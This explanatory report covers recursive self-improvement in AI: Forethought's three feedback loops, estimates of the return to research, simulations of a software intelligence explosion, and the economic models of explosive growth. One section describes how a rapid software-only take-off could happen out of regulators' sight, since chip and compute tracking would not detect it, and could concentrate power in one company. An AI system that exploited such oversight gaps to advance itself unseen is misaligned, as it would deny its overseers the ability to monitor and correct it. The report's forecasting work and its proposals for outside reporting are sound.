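# How Recursive Self-Improvement Scenarios Affect AI Timelines, Competitive Leads and the Economy

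## How AI can speed up its own development

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then help develop the next ones. This was a subject of speculation for decades, but since 2025 the companies that build the most advanced models have used these models for much of their programming and a growing part of their research. How much this speeds up AI progress affects when AI overtakes human experts, whether the leading developers can keep their lead, and what happens to economic growth, jobs and wages.

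Few people dispute that AI now does much of the work of developing AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In November METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an assessment commissioned by Anthropic. Its main estimate, as reported in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that Anthropic's scores on standard tests rose in one year by as much as they would earlier have risen in two, and that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. People still steer the work. *Recursive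 Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND Corporation paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

Forecasters draw opposite conclusions from such news. The AI 2027 forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will most likely arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's finding, according to the newsletter Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself, but calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam wrote two months before METR's assessment came out, so he could not take it into account. But a doubling of Anthropic's pace would not settle the disagreement. If the pace doubles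 once and stays there, ten years of progress at the old speed would take five. If each faster year of research produces AI that speeds up the next, the same progress could take a small fraction of that time. If the remaining problems get harder more quickly than the AI improves, the pace would fall back.

### The origin of the idea and the quarrel over its name

The argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

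I. J. Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion may be too certain, because a better designer also faces a harder job once the easy improvements are gone. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson described two opposing effects on growth in every economic era. Innovators use up the easiest innovations, but a larger economy lets people explore more possible ones. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, similarly asks how much additional thinking results from putting more thinking into the design of minds.

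By 2026, people were using "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In a note, METR researchers observe that Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any feedback in which a model's capabilities help improve models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In its June essay, Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied it to signs, reported by Anthropic, that AI was helping to speed up AI research.

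Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the June essay, has since named the two senses. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes his terms: "maximalist", in which AI designs its successor alone, and "prosaic", a compounding rise in the productivity of AI companies. Much public argument about whether recursive self-improvement "has started" depends on which sense is meant. It probably has in the prosaic sense, but it has not in the maximalist sense, to which Clark gives a better than 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028, as Axios reports. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, criticises the technical literature's vocabulary of "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" for conflating very different ambitions.

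In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists (2026) set aside the term "recursive self-improvement" for technical purposes and study self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Full automation of research would not necessarily produce this. A company could replace its whole research staff with AI, speed up at first, and then slow down as good ideas became scarce. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which happens in certain equations but which no one expects to observe. Most other writers use the phrase more loosely, for very fast and accelerating progress driven by AI's own research.

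### Software, chips, factories and money

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, identifies three feedback loops in what Good treated as the single activity of machines designing machines. The loops differ in what AI has to do and how long each round takes.

In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training. The same chips then produce better AI, which looks for further improvements. Each round takes about three months, the time needed to train a new leading model, though adjustments after training can take only days or weeks.

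The chip-technology loop requires AI that can do the intellectual work of researchers at firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC uses. Better chip designs and manufacturing methods let the same number of factories produce more computing power. Manufacturers must first install the new technology in their plants and then make enough new chips to matter, which takes many months.

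In the chip-production loop, AI and robots do the rest of the work of making chips. They mine and transport the materials, and they build and run the factories. New factories take years to build.

Forethought expects AI to take over these jobs in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it and train on the results. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice inside firms that do not build AI models, and its experiments are physical, which makes feedback slower and more expensive for an automated researcher. Factory work also depends on robotics, where progress has been relatively slow. The software loop keeps running when the others start, so each stage adds a loop to those already running, and Forethought gives odds for each stage.

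| Work that AI has taken over | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress then accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | About three months to train a model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Software and chip research | Many months to produce new chips | About 75% | About 18 orders of magnitude |
| Software, chip research and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | About 23 orders of magnitude |

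An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability, so it triples when a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the computing power.

These numbers are judgements that Forethought labels "very rough", based on historical data about how much progress a given amount of research has produced. The odds assume that AI has already fully taken over the work in the left-hand column. They also leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, and Forethought says the overall likelihood is lower.

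Forethought gives the chip-technology loop a 65 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration on its own, and the chip-production loop an 80 per cent chance. If the loops succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be 82.5 per cent for software and chip technology, and 96.5 per cent when chip production is included. Forethought's combined estimates are lower, at 75 and 90 per cent. This fits a point in its companion note that all the loops would weaken together if extra intelligence turned out not to help research much.

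The evidence for the upper limits is even weaker. For software, Forethought supposes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, while a human learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴. AI would therefore have to improve by five orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as people do, and Forethought guesses that seven more are possible beyond that. For chips, it estimates room for about two orders of magnitude with current technology, or six if engineers approach Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary computation. Increasing chip production could add five more using the energy available on Earth, and a further nine using all the energy of the sun. Forethought equates the 12 orders of magnitude from software with about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, provided that the recent relation between effective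 compute and capability holds far outside the range observed so far.

A higher limit on AI progress allows it to get faster as well as go further, because accelerating progress needs room to speed up. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid burst of software progress slows after about three orders of magnitude, and further progress has to wait for chips and factories. People living through the burst could easily mistake it for the start of something much larger.

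Cunningham and colleagues add a further, economic loop to their model. More capable AI raises economic output, some of that output pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. The loop also runs inside a single company when a better model brings in revenue that the company spends on chips, an effect that Cunningham and colleagues call "self-evidently already occurring". This economic loop can run without AI doing any research. It is slower than the software loop when it works through the whole economy, and it currently also depends heavily on expectations, because AI companies fund most of their expansion with investors' money rather than sales revenue.

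### What a doubling of effort buys

Whether any of these loops speeds up or dies away depends on how much output rises when input rises. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in output caused by a one per cent change in input. An elasticity below 1 means diminishing returns. For example, if one per cent more researchers produce half a per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the researchers raises discoveries by about 41 per cent.

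Positive feedback accelerates growth only if output rises by a larger proportion than input, as Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates. Suppose 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output is added to the input. The input then grows by 2 units, or 1 per cent. Later, the input has doubled to 400. If output has also doubled, to 40, the input grows by 4 units, which is still 1 per cent. If output has risen to 80, growth is 2 per cent, so the loop is accelerating. If output has risen only to 30, growth falls to 0.75 per cent.

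For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues begin with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *R* for research effort, it reads:

**new ideas per year = R^λ × A^(1−β)**

"New ideas" here means the yearly gain in *A*. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new ideas to effort. It falls below 1 when researchers duplicate or hinder one another's work. The exponent 1−β describes how past progress affects current research. If β (beta) is 0, every advance makes the next one proportionally easier, and a constant research staff can keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is 1, the same staff adds a constant absolute amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the total grows. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found β to be well above 0, with steady growth requiring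 ever more researchers.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, R^λ / A^β. Progress raises the bottom of this fraction and effort raises the top. For growth to hold steady, the two must rise by the same factor, and that happens when efficiency goes through λ/β doublings for each doubling of effort. This ratio is the return to research:

**r = λ / β**

Doubling research effort produces two doublings of algorithmic efficiency if r is 2, and half a doubling if r is 0.5.

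While people do the research, r only determines how fast the field must hire to keep up its pace. Once AI supplies the research effort, doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If r is below 1, each gain in efficiency adds less research effort than the next gain requires, so growth slows. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant exponential rate.

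Much of this argument depends on *R* keeping pace with *A*. AI systems doing research need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them, and a fixed stock of chips may not allow twice as many experiments when *A* doubles. On the other hand, a better model may be worth more than two copies of the old one. While people still do part of the work, doubling efficiency less than doubles research effort, so r has to exceed 1 by some margin for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by multiplying r by two more elasticities, that of research effort to AI capabilities and that of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, and they put its current value below 1 but rising.

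### Ten doublings

Small differences in r matter a great deal. Suppose AI supplies all the research effort, β is 1, and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 4 months. At that pace, efficiency would grow eightfold in a year, which is within the range of roughly three to ten times a year in the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. Each doubling then takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 15 per cent more if r is 0.8.

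| Return to research | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 4 months | 2.3 months | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| r = 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| r = 0.8 | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months | 81 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, which Forethought equates to roughly one GPT-sized jump. The jump takes just under two years if r is 1.2 and almost seven if r is 0.8. An observer would have trouble telling the two cases apart early on, because the second doubling takes 3.5 months in the fast case and 4.6 months in the slow one. Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1, and the gap between 0.8 and 1.2 is well within their uncertainty.

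In the fast case, the equation eventually stops being believable. Extended past the tenth doubling, it predicts infinitely many doublings within the first 31 months, which is the "infinity in finite time" of the strict definition. Long before then, the predicted pace conflicts with the delays described earlier, because the tenth doubling takes about five weeks and training a new leading model takes about three months. To keep up that pace, AI would have to get its gains from quicker adjustments after training, or shorten the training itself. The value of r also changes. As software nears its ceiling, returns fall, r drops below 1, and growth levels off in an S-curve. In the slow case, efficiency still rises a thousandfold, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

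### Where the forecasts part

Most forecasts rest on one of three views of this feedback. The first is that software alone is enough to sustain the acceleration, because r is above 1, or close enough, and AI can advance a long way on existing chips before physical limits slow it. The second is that software will run short of ideas or computing power, so sustained acceleration has to wait for better chips, more factories and the revenue to pay for them. This kind of take-off starts later and more slowly but can go further. The third is that the speed-up stays narrow or fades. AI may become very good at AI research and other work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, without becoming much better at the tasks that make up most of the economy. Or it may run out of the kinds of improvements it is good at finding, without making progress on the rest.

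Some of the disagreement is about different time spans, since a person can hold one view about the next two years and another about the next twenty. The rest is about facts. Does r for software stay above 1 after the easy ideas have been found? Can smarter researchers make advances with the same amount of computing power for experiments, or does every advance need more? Does skill at improving algorithms carry over to work where nobody can quickly check the answer? Can AI shorten the months it takes to make chips and the years it takes to build a factory, or will those delays limit progress however fast research goes?

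## The view that software alone is enough

On this view, AI that can do all the work of AI researchers would make years of progress within months, using only existing chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) hold the supply of chips constant to test whether AI-driven software progress could keep accelerating on its own. They expect the real odds of an intelligence explosion to be higher than their analysis implies, because companies will keep buying chips.

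Eth and Davidson's argument starts with the size of the AI workforce. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run a huge number of copies. In early 2025, they estimated that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. They guess that if that many copies were as capable as top researchers, AI software might double in efficiency every month or two instead of every six months. The first such systems could be much less productive. If a system has to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people, until better software reduces the computation needed.

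Eth and Davidson imagine AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers instead of one. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If every later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, efficiency reaches infinity in the equation after eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the first three doublings take two months, three months, and four and a half months. The pace stays constant when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before, which is where the return to research, r, equals 1.

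Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes a month. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think leading AI systems now improve by roughly that much each year from software and chips together. With an r of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

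### How far different authors go

Eth and Davidson conclude that a software explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes, and that no one can be confident either way.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects a more dramatic change. One of its members estimated in February 2026 that existing AI was speeding up research by less than 50 per cent, because it could do only some parts of the job. The estimate appeared in a comment on *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay by the AI policy writer Dean Ball on Hyperdimensional. The group expects the explosion at roughly the point of full automation, so a modest speed-up before then is consistent with its view.

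Ball considers an explosion possible but thinks a milder outcome is more likely. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better software lets a company get four times as much out of its computing power each year. Ten times as many researchers might in theory raise that to forty times. Ball thinks this is unlikely because human researchers may already be finding most of the practical improvements. If so, the yearly gain might rise only to eightfold, or to 4.8-fold. In the second essay, his low case is a noticeably better model every one or two months, compared with every three or four now. His high case is superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years after automation begins in earnest.

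Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's June essay, describe three futures:

- The trend stalls, either because more chips and data do not produce good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. They think this is unlikely.
- AI does most of the development work, while people choose the directions and judge the results. They think the evidence points to this future.
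- AI designs its own successors. They call this plausible, and expect the pace to depend on the supply of computing power or on how quickly AI finds ways to use it better.

Unlike Eth and Davidson, Favaro and Clark do not claim that existing chips would be enough. But they argue that AI can keep speeding up research without having great ideas of its own. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. Most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude already does well.

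### A simulation of the months after automation

Davidson and Houlden estimate the speed and size of the software explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the thinking that goes into research by 900, while the computing power for experiments stays the same.

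In Davidson and Houlden's central case, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up software progress by a factor of 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 2.8, for a total of about 15. The total is far below 900 (30 times 30) because experiments still need computing power and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy improvements by then. The speedup is measured against the pace of 2020 to 2024, so a company whose progress has since doubled, as METR estimates for Anthropic, has already had part of it.

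Davidson and Houlden use a central value of 1.2 for r after this jump, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates at first. They count an improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. A more capable model therefore counts as better software even if it costs the same to run.

How long the acceleration lasts also depends on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first fully automated researchers take about 10,000 times as much computing power to train as a person uses to learn. They think AI could become even more efficient than people, partly because people learn from so little data. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in perhaps a billion pieces of data in 30 years. Language models learn most efficiently with about 20 pieces of data for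 each adjustable number in the model. If the same ratio applied to brains, training that balanced size and data better could match a brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computing power, though they note that the best ratio for a brain could be completely different. They put the limit on software improvement 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

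In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, so progress begins to slow after about two of the 11 orders of magnitude. If r starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for more than 70 per cent of the way. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the assumption of a steady decline could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limit if further advances need huge experiments, or hold up until software has almost reached it.

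They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges, and obtained the following chances.

| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

It took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from that ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A jump of this size would start from AI that already matched human researchers. Davidson and Houlden do not expect 30 years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI. They give about a 20 per cent chance that the explosion would be faster than in the AI Futures Project's median scenario, so that scenario is towards the fast end of their range.

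The chance of three years of AI progress in one year depends mostly on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. If software progress became eight times faster and stayed at that pace, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress overall. Three years of AI progress in one would need a speed-up of 6, and ten years would need 20. About 60 per cent of the simulated speed-ups exceed 6 and 17 per cent exceed 20, so assuming a constant pace after the initial jump gives almost the same one-year odds as the full simulation.

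Accelerating progress matters more for the extreme outcomes. If the pace stayed constant, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be about 20 per cent, half the simulated figure, and ten years in four months would be impossible. Davidson and Houlden also simulated gradual automation, raising the central value of r to 1.7 and the central distance to the limit from 11 to 14 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year rose only from 56 to 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years rose from 17 to 32 per cent. But if r is very low, such as 0.4, an eightfold speed-up fades so quickly that the first year brings only about one ordinary year of AI progress.

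The time needed to train each new model makes little difference in the simulation. Davidson and Houlden assume developers would use some of their software gains to shorten training, and the one-year odds change by no more than two percentage points. The limit on software progress is a larger source of uncertainty. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a range for this limit that a LessWrong reader called too narrow. One of its authors agreed that a much wider range would be fair, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

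### Estimating r from past software

No company has fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from software that people improved. Researchers compare how many times a program's efficiency doubled with how many times the cumulative research effort behind it doubled. They usually measure effort by the number of people in the field. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, provides most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson use.

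| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Not listed |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Linear programming finds the best way to allocate limited resources, Boolean satisfiability programs solve logical puzzles, and reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error. Most of the central estimates of returns to research effort are above 1, but only one has an interval entirely above 1. Computer chess has the best data, and its estimate is below 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, who studied the chess program Stockfish, warn that the common shortcut of dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort probably overstates the returns in chess substantially. Epoch AI's *Do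 the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds that the simple model exaggerates the case for an explosion when a field also benefits from software progress elsewhere.

Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision because it is the field closest to modern AI. They then raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures miss new abilities and the gains that developers make after a model's main training. Finally, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed supply of chips. Davidson and Houlden explain each adjustment behind their own central value.

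| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers make further gains after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer explore new, larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns decline as software advances up to 2030 | 1.2 |

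The final figure is close to the original one because large adjustments almost cancel out. The first adjustment, a doubling, is based on small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from gains in running efficiency, without counting new abilities, and get between 1 and 2. But this estimate doesn't include their deductions for a fixed supply of chips, which would lower it to between about 0.4 and 0.8. The case for an r above 1 therefore relies heavily on more capable AI being worth much more to research than extra copies of the same AI.

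### The part that growing computing power played

The main weakness of this evidence is that researchers and computing power grew together. If bigger computers produced many of the past advances, crediting those advances to researchers overstates r for a company that gains millions of AI researchers but no chips. Eth and Davidson call this an open question. Researchers may also have found easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and those would run out sooner if the scale stopped growing.

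Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an advance made it possible to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. AI could also rely more on small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. With so many researchers available, a company could check each experiment for mistakes before running it, stop it once the important results were in, and study those results in depth. It could also focus on techniques that need relatively little computing power, such as prompting and brief additional training. Eth and Davidson accept that these workarounds might be slower than having more chips, so they lower their estimate of r.

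Davidson and Houlden also think the most important experiments are those almost as large as the training of a leading model. These models grew along with computing power, so companies could not run more experiments of this kind than before. If they are right, growing computing power contributed less to past software progress than its growth suggests, which is why they deduct only a quarter, from 4 to 3, for the loss of extra computing power.

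*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a larger deduction. According to an automated summary on the EA Forum, it cuts the returns to about a third of their original value, which puts them below 1. It attributes two thirds of research input to computing power, so doubling the researchers without adding chips increases the input by only a third of a doubling. If Davidson and Houlden divided their figure of 4 by three, instead of making their own two deductions for hardware, r would be 1.3, and about 0.9 after their last adjustment. A somewhat greater role for computing power would therefore change their central forecast from acceleration to slowdown, although the initial jump would still happen.

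### A sudden take-off that outsiders may not see

If software is enough, the fastest progress would come soon after a company automated its research, because it would not have to wait for new chips or factories. People outside the company might get little warning. Eth and Davidson point out that most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking either chips or the computing power used in training, and neither would have to change during a software explosion. They suggest that companies report their software progress to trusted outsiders and, before training or releasing new models, test whether those models could automate research.

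The leading company would also have good reason to keep its best model to itself, because chips used to serve customers can't be used for research. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that he expects the automation of research to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". If automation sped up software progress eightfold, a company that automated its research three months before its nearest rival would make two years' worth of software progress in those three months, equivalent to about one year of overall AI progress. Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, but expects an explosion that also needed chips and factories to involve many countries and industries.

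AI could go far beyond human experts within a year while most factories, hospitals and public services still worked much as before. Ball suggests the public may not notice much difference, like someone watching one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic expect daily life to change more slowly than AI research even if AI fully takes over its own development, because no amount of intelligence can immediately reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades.

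## The view that chips, factories and the wider economy must join in

Estimates of r, the return to software research, fall on either side of 1, but people who doubt that software alone is enough don't need to show that r is far below 1. A software loop too weak to sustain itself might still accelerate if better chips, more factories and a growing economy support it.

A software-only explosion might also stall for lack of experiments. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI research probably needs both thinking and experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between them, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is below 1, adding more thinking eventually achieves almost nothing without more experiments. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that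 value, they say, a software-only explosion would die out before software became ten times as efficient. They know of no good estimate for AI research, so the manufacturing figure is a rough guide at best.

### Two loops that fail alone and work together

Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chip technology, so doubling either software efficiency or chip performance doubles the research effort. Suppose also that each doubling of research effort yields 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance. Both returns are below 1, so neither software progress nor chip progress can sustain acceleration alone.

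The table starts with one doubling of research effort and shows how many further doublings of effort each round adds.

| What AI improves | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Chip technology only | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Both | 1.30 | 1.69 | 2.20 | 2.86 |

If only software improves, the gains shrink every round and add up to about 2.3 doublings. If chips improve too, advances in either one supply more researchers for work on both, so the two returns add up to 1.3 and the gains grow. All rounds in the table are equally long, but new chips take many months to arrive, which would slow the combined loop at first.

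*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who wrote it with two other researchers, also wrote the simulation of a software explosion. The new model also assumes that ideas get harder to find, but it contains several research sectors, including AI algorithms and computing hardware. These sectors form an "innovation network", in which progress or automation in one makes research in the others more productive.

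### Output that pays for more research

The model also contains an economic loop, which can make growth accelerate when the research loops are slightly too weak to do so alone. Suppose the returns in the example were 0.5 for software and 0.4 for chip technology, so that they added up to 0.9 and the gains would fade. AI systems also do ordinary paid work. If doubling the number of AI workers raised the economy's output by 11 per cent, or 0.15 doublings, and companies spent a constant share of output on chips, the number of chips would also rise by 11 per cent. The three returns would then add up to 1.05, and growth would accelerate.

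In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson and colleagues express the condition in money. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. The return includes what AI workers produce directly, what their research adds to productivity, and what the economy gains by reinvesting the extra output in computing power. In this model, whether growth becomes explosive depends on three things:

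- the share of income that goes to workers today
- how quickly returns diminish in research on AI algorithms, chips and other technology
- the share of tasks that AI has taken over in each sector.

Davidson and colleagues based the second item on published estimates of past returns to research. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, growth in the model becomes explosive when that share reaches just 13 per cent. At 8 per cent, the economy's long-run growth rate only doubles.

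The effect rises so steeply because each gain produces further gains. If each extra dollar of output leads to another 50 cents, which leads to another 25, and so on, the total comes to 2 dollars. If each dollar leads to another 90 cents, the total is 10 dollars. If it leads to a full dollar, the total has no limit.

The threshold is low in large part because research on computing hardware has historically suffered much less from diminishing returns than research in other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research therefore does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. This reliance on hardware is also a weak point, because past returns may not last as current chip technology approaches its limits.

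### A singularity within six years

In one of the model's simulations, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. Output becomes infinite within six years, which economists call a singularity. In practice, growth would become too fast for the model to describe. The 5 per cent is below the general threshold of 13 per cent, but fully automating software research makes up for the difference. The six years start once AI has taken over these tasks, but current AI hasn't fully taken over software research.

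Davidson and colleagues based the simulation on recent trends in AI progress, but they call this an "illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration". The simulation's most important assumption is that shortages of human work never hold back the rest of the economy. Suppose AI does 20 per cent of all tasks, and the number of AI workers rises a thousandfold while people do as much as before. The model's Cobb-Douglas equation makes output about four times as large, and still more AI workers would raise it further. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5 rather than 1, as Cobb-Douglas implies, the same thousandfold increase would raise output by only about 25 per cent. Even an unlimited number of AI workers could not raise it above that, because the work that only people can do would limit output.

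Davidson and colleagues believe that real economies have such bottlenecks, but reply that AI could keep taking over new tasks. In the second case above, AI workers could raise output by at most 67 per cent, rather than 25 per cent, if AI did 40 per cent of tasks, and output could grow tenfold if AI did 90 per cent. How quickly AI learns new tasks would then matter more than the number of AI workers. The economists Jones and Tonetti also include continuing automation in their model, but conclude from the historical record that growth would accelerate very slowly.

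Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just past the 13 per cent threshold might still take many decades to reach extreme growth. They present the model as evidence that explosive growth is possible and leave open how likely it is.

### Why ordinary work might matter more than research

Erdil and Barnett go further and doubt that research will be AI's main contribution to growth. Output per unit of labour in the United States rose by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about a fifth of this growth, or 0.4 percentage points, to public and private research. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

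One per cent more labour raises US output by about 0.6 per cent, which Erdil and Barnett estimate is around five times the effect of one per cent more research. They expect AI to contribute most to growth by taking over ordinary jobs. The larger economy could then invest more of its output in equipment and get better at production by doing more of it. They think this could raise growth to ten times its present rate or more, and that AI progress itself would come mainly from more computing power.

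These figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Erdil and Barnett say the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Adding one per cent to research labour is therefore far cheaper than adding one per cent to all labour, and by their own estimates an extra AI worker doing research would add about four times as much to economic output as one working elsewhere. However, they point out that companies keep only part of the benefit of their research, since others can use the results. A company may therefore earn more by using its AI for ordinary work, even if the whole economy would gain more from research.

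Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI able to do a whole research job could do most other jobs too. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do could be done through abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six was among the five most important. The tasks that required more than reasoning included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They concluded that AI would take over a large share of routine jobs before it could fully automate research.

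Medical scientists are a poor comparison for AI researchers, who do nearly all their work on computers. AI research could therefore be an exception to the order that Erdil and Barnett expect, even if they are right about medicine. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a critique on the EA Forum, describes their argument as important if true because many people expect an intelligence explosion before an industrial one.

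### A model of the whole loop

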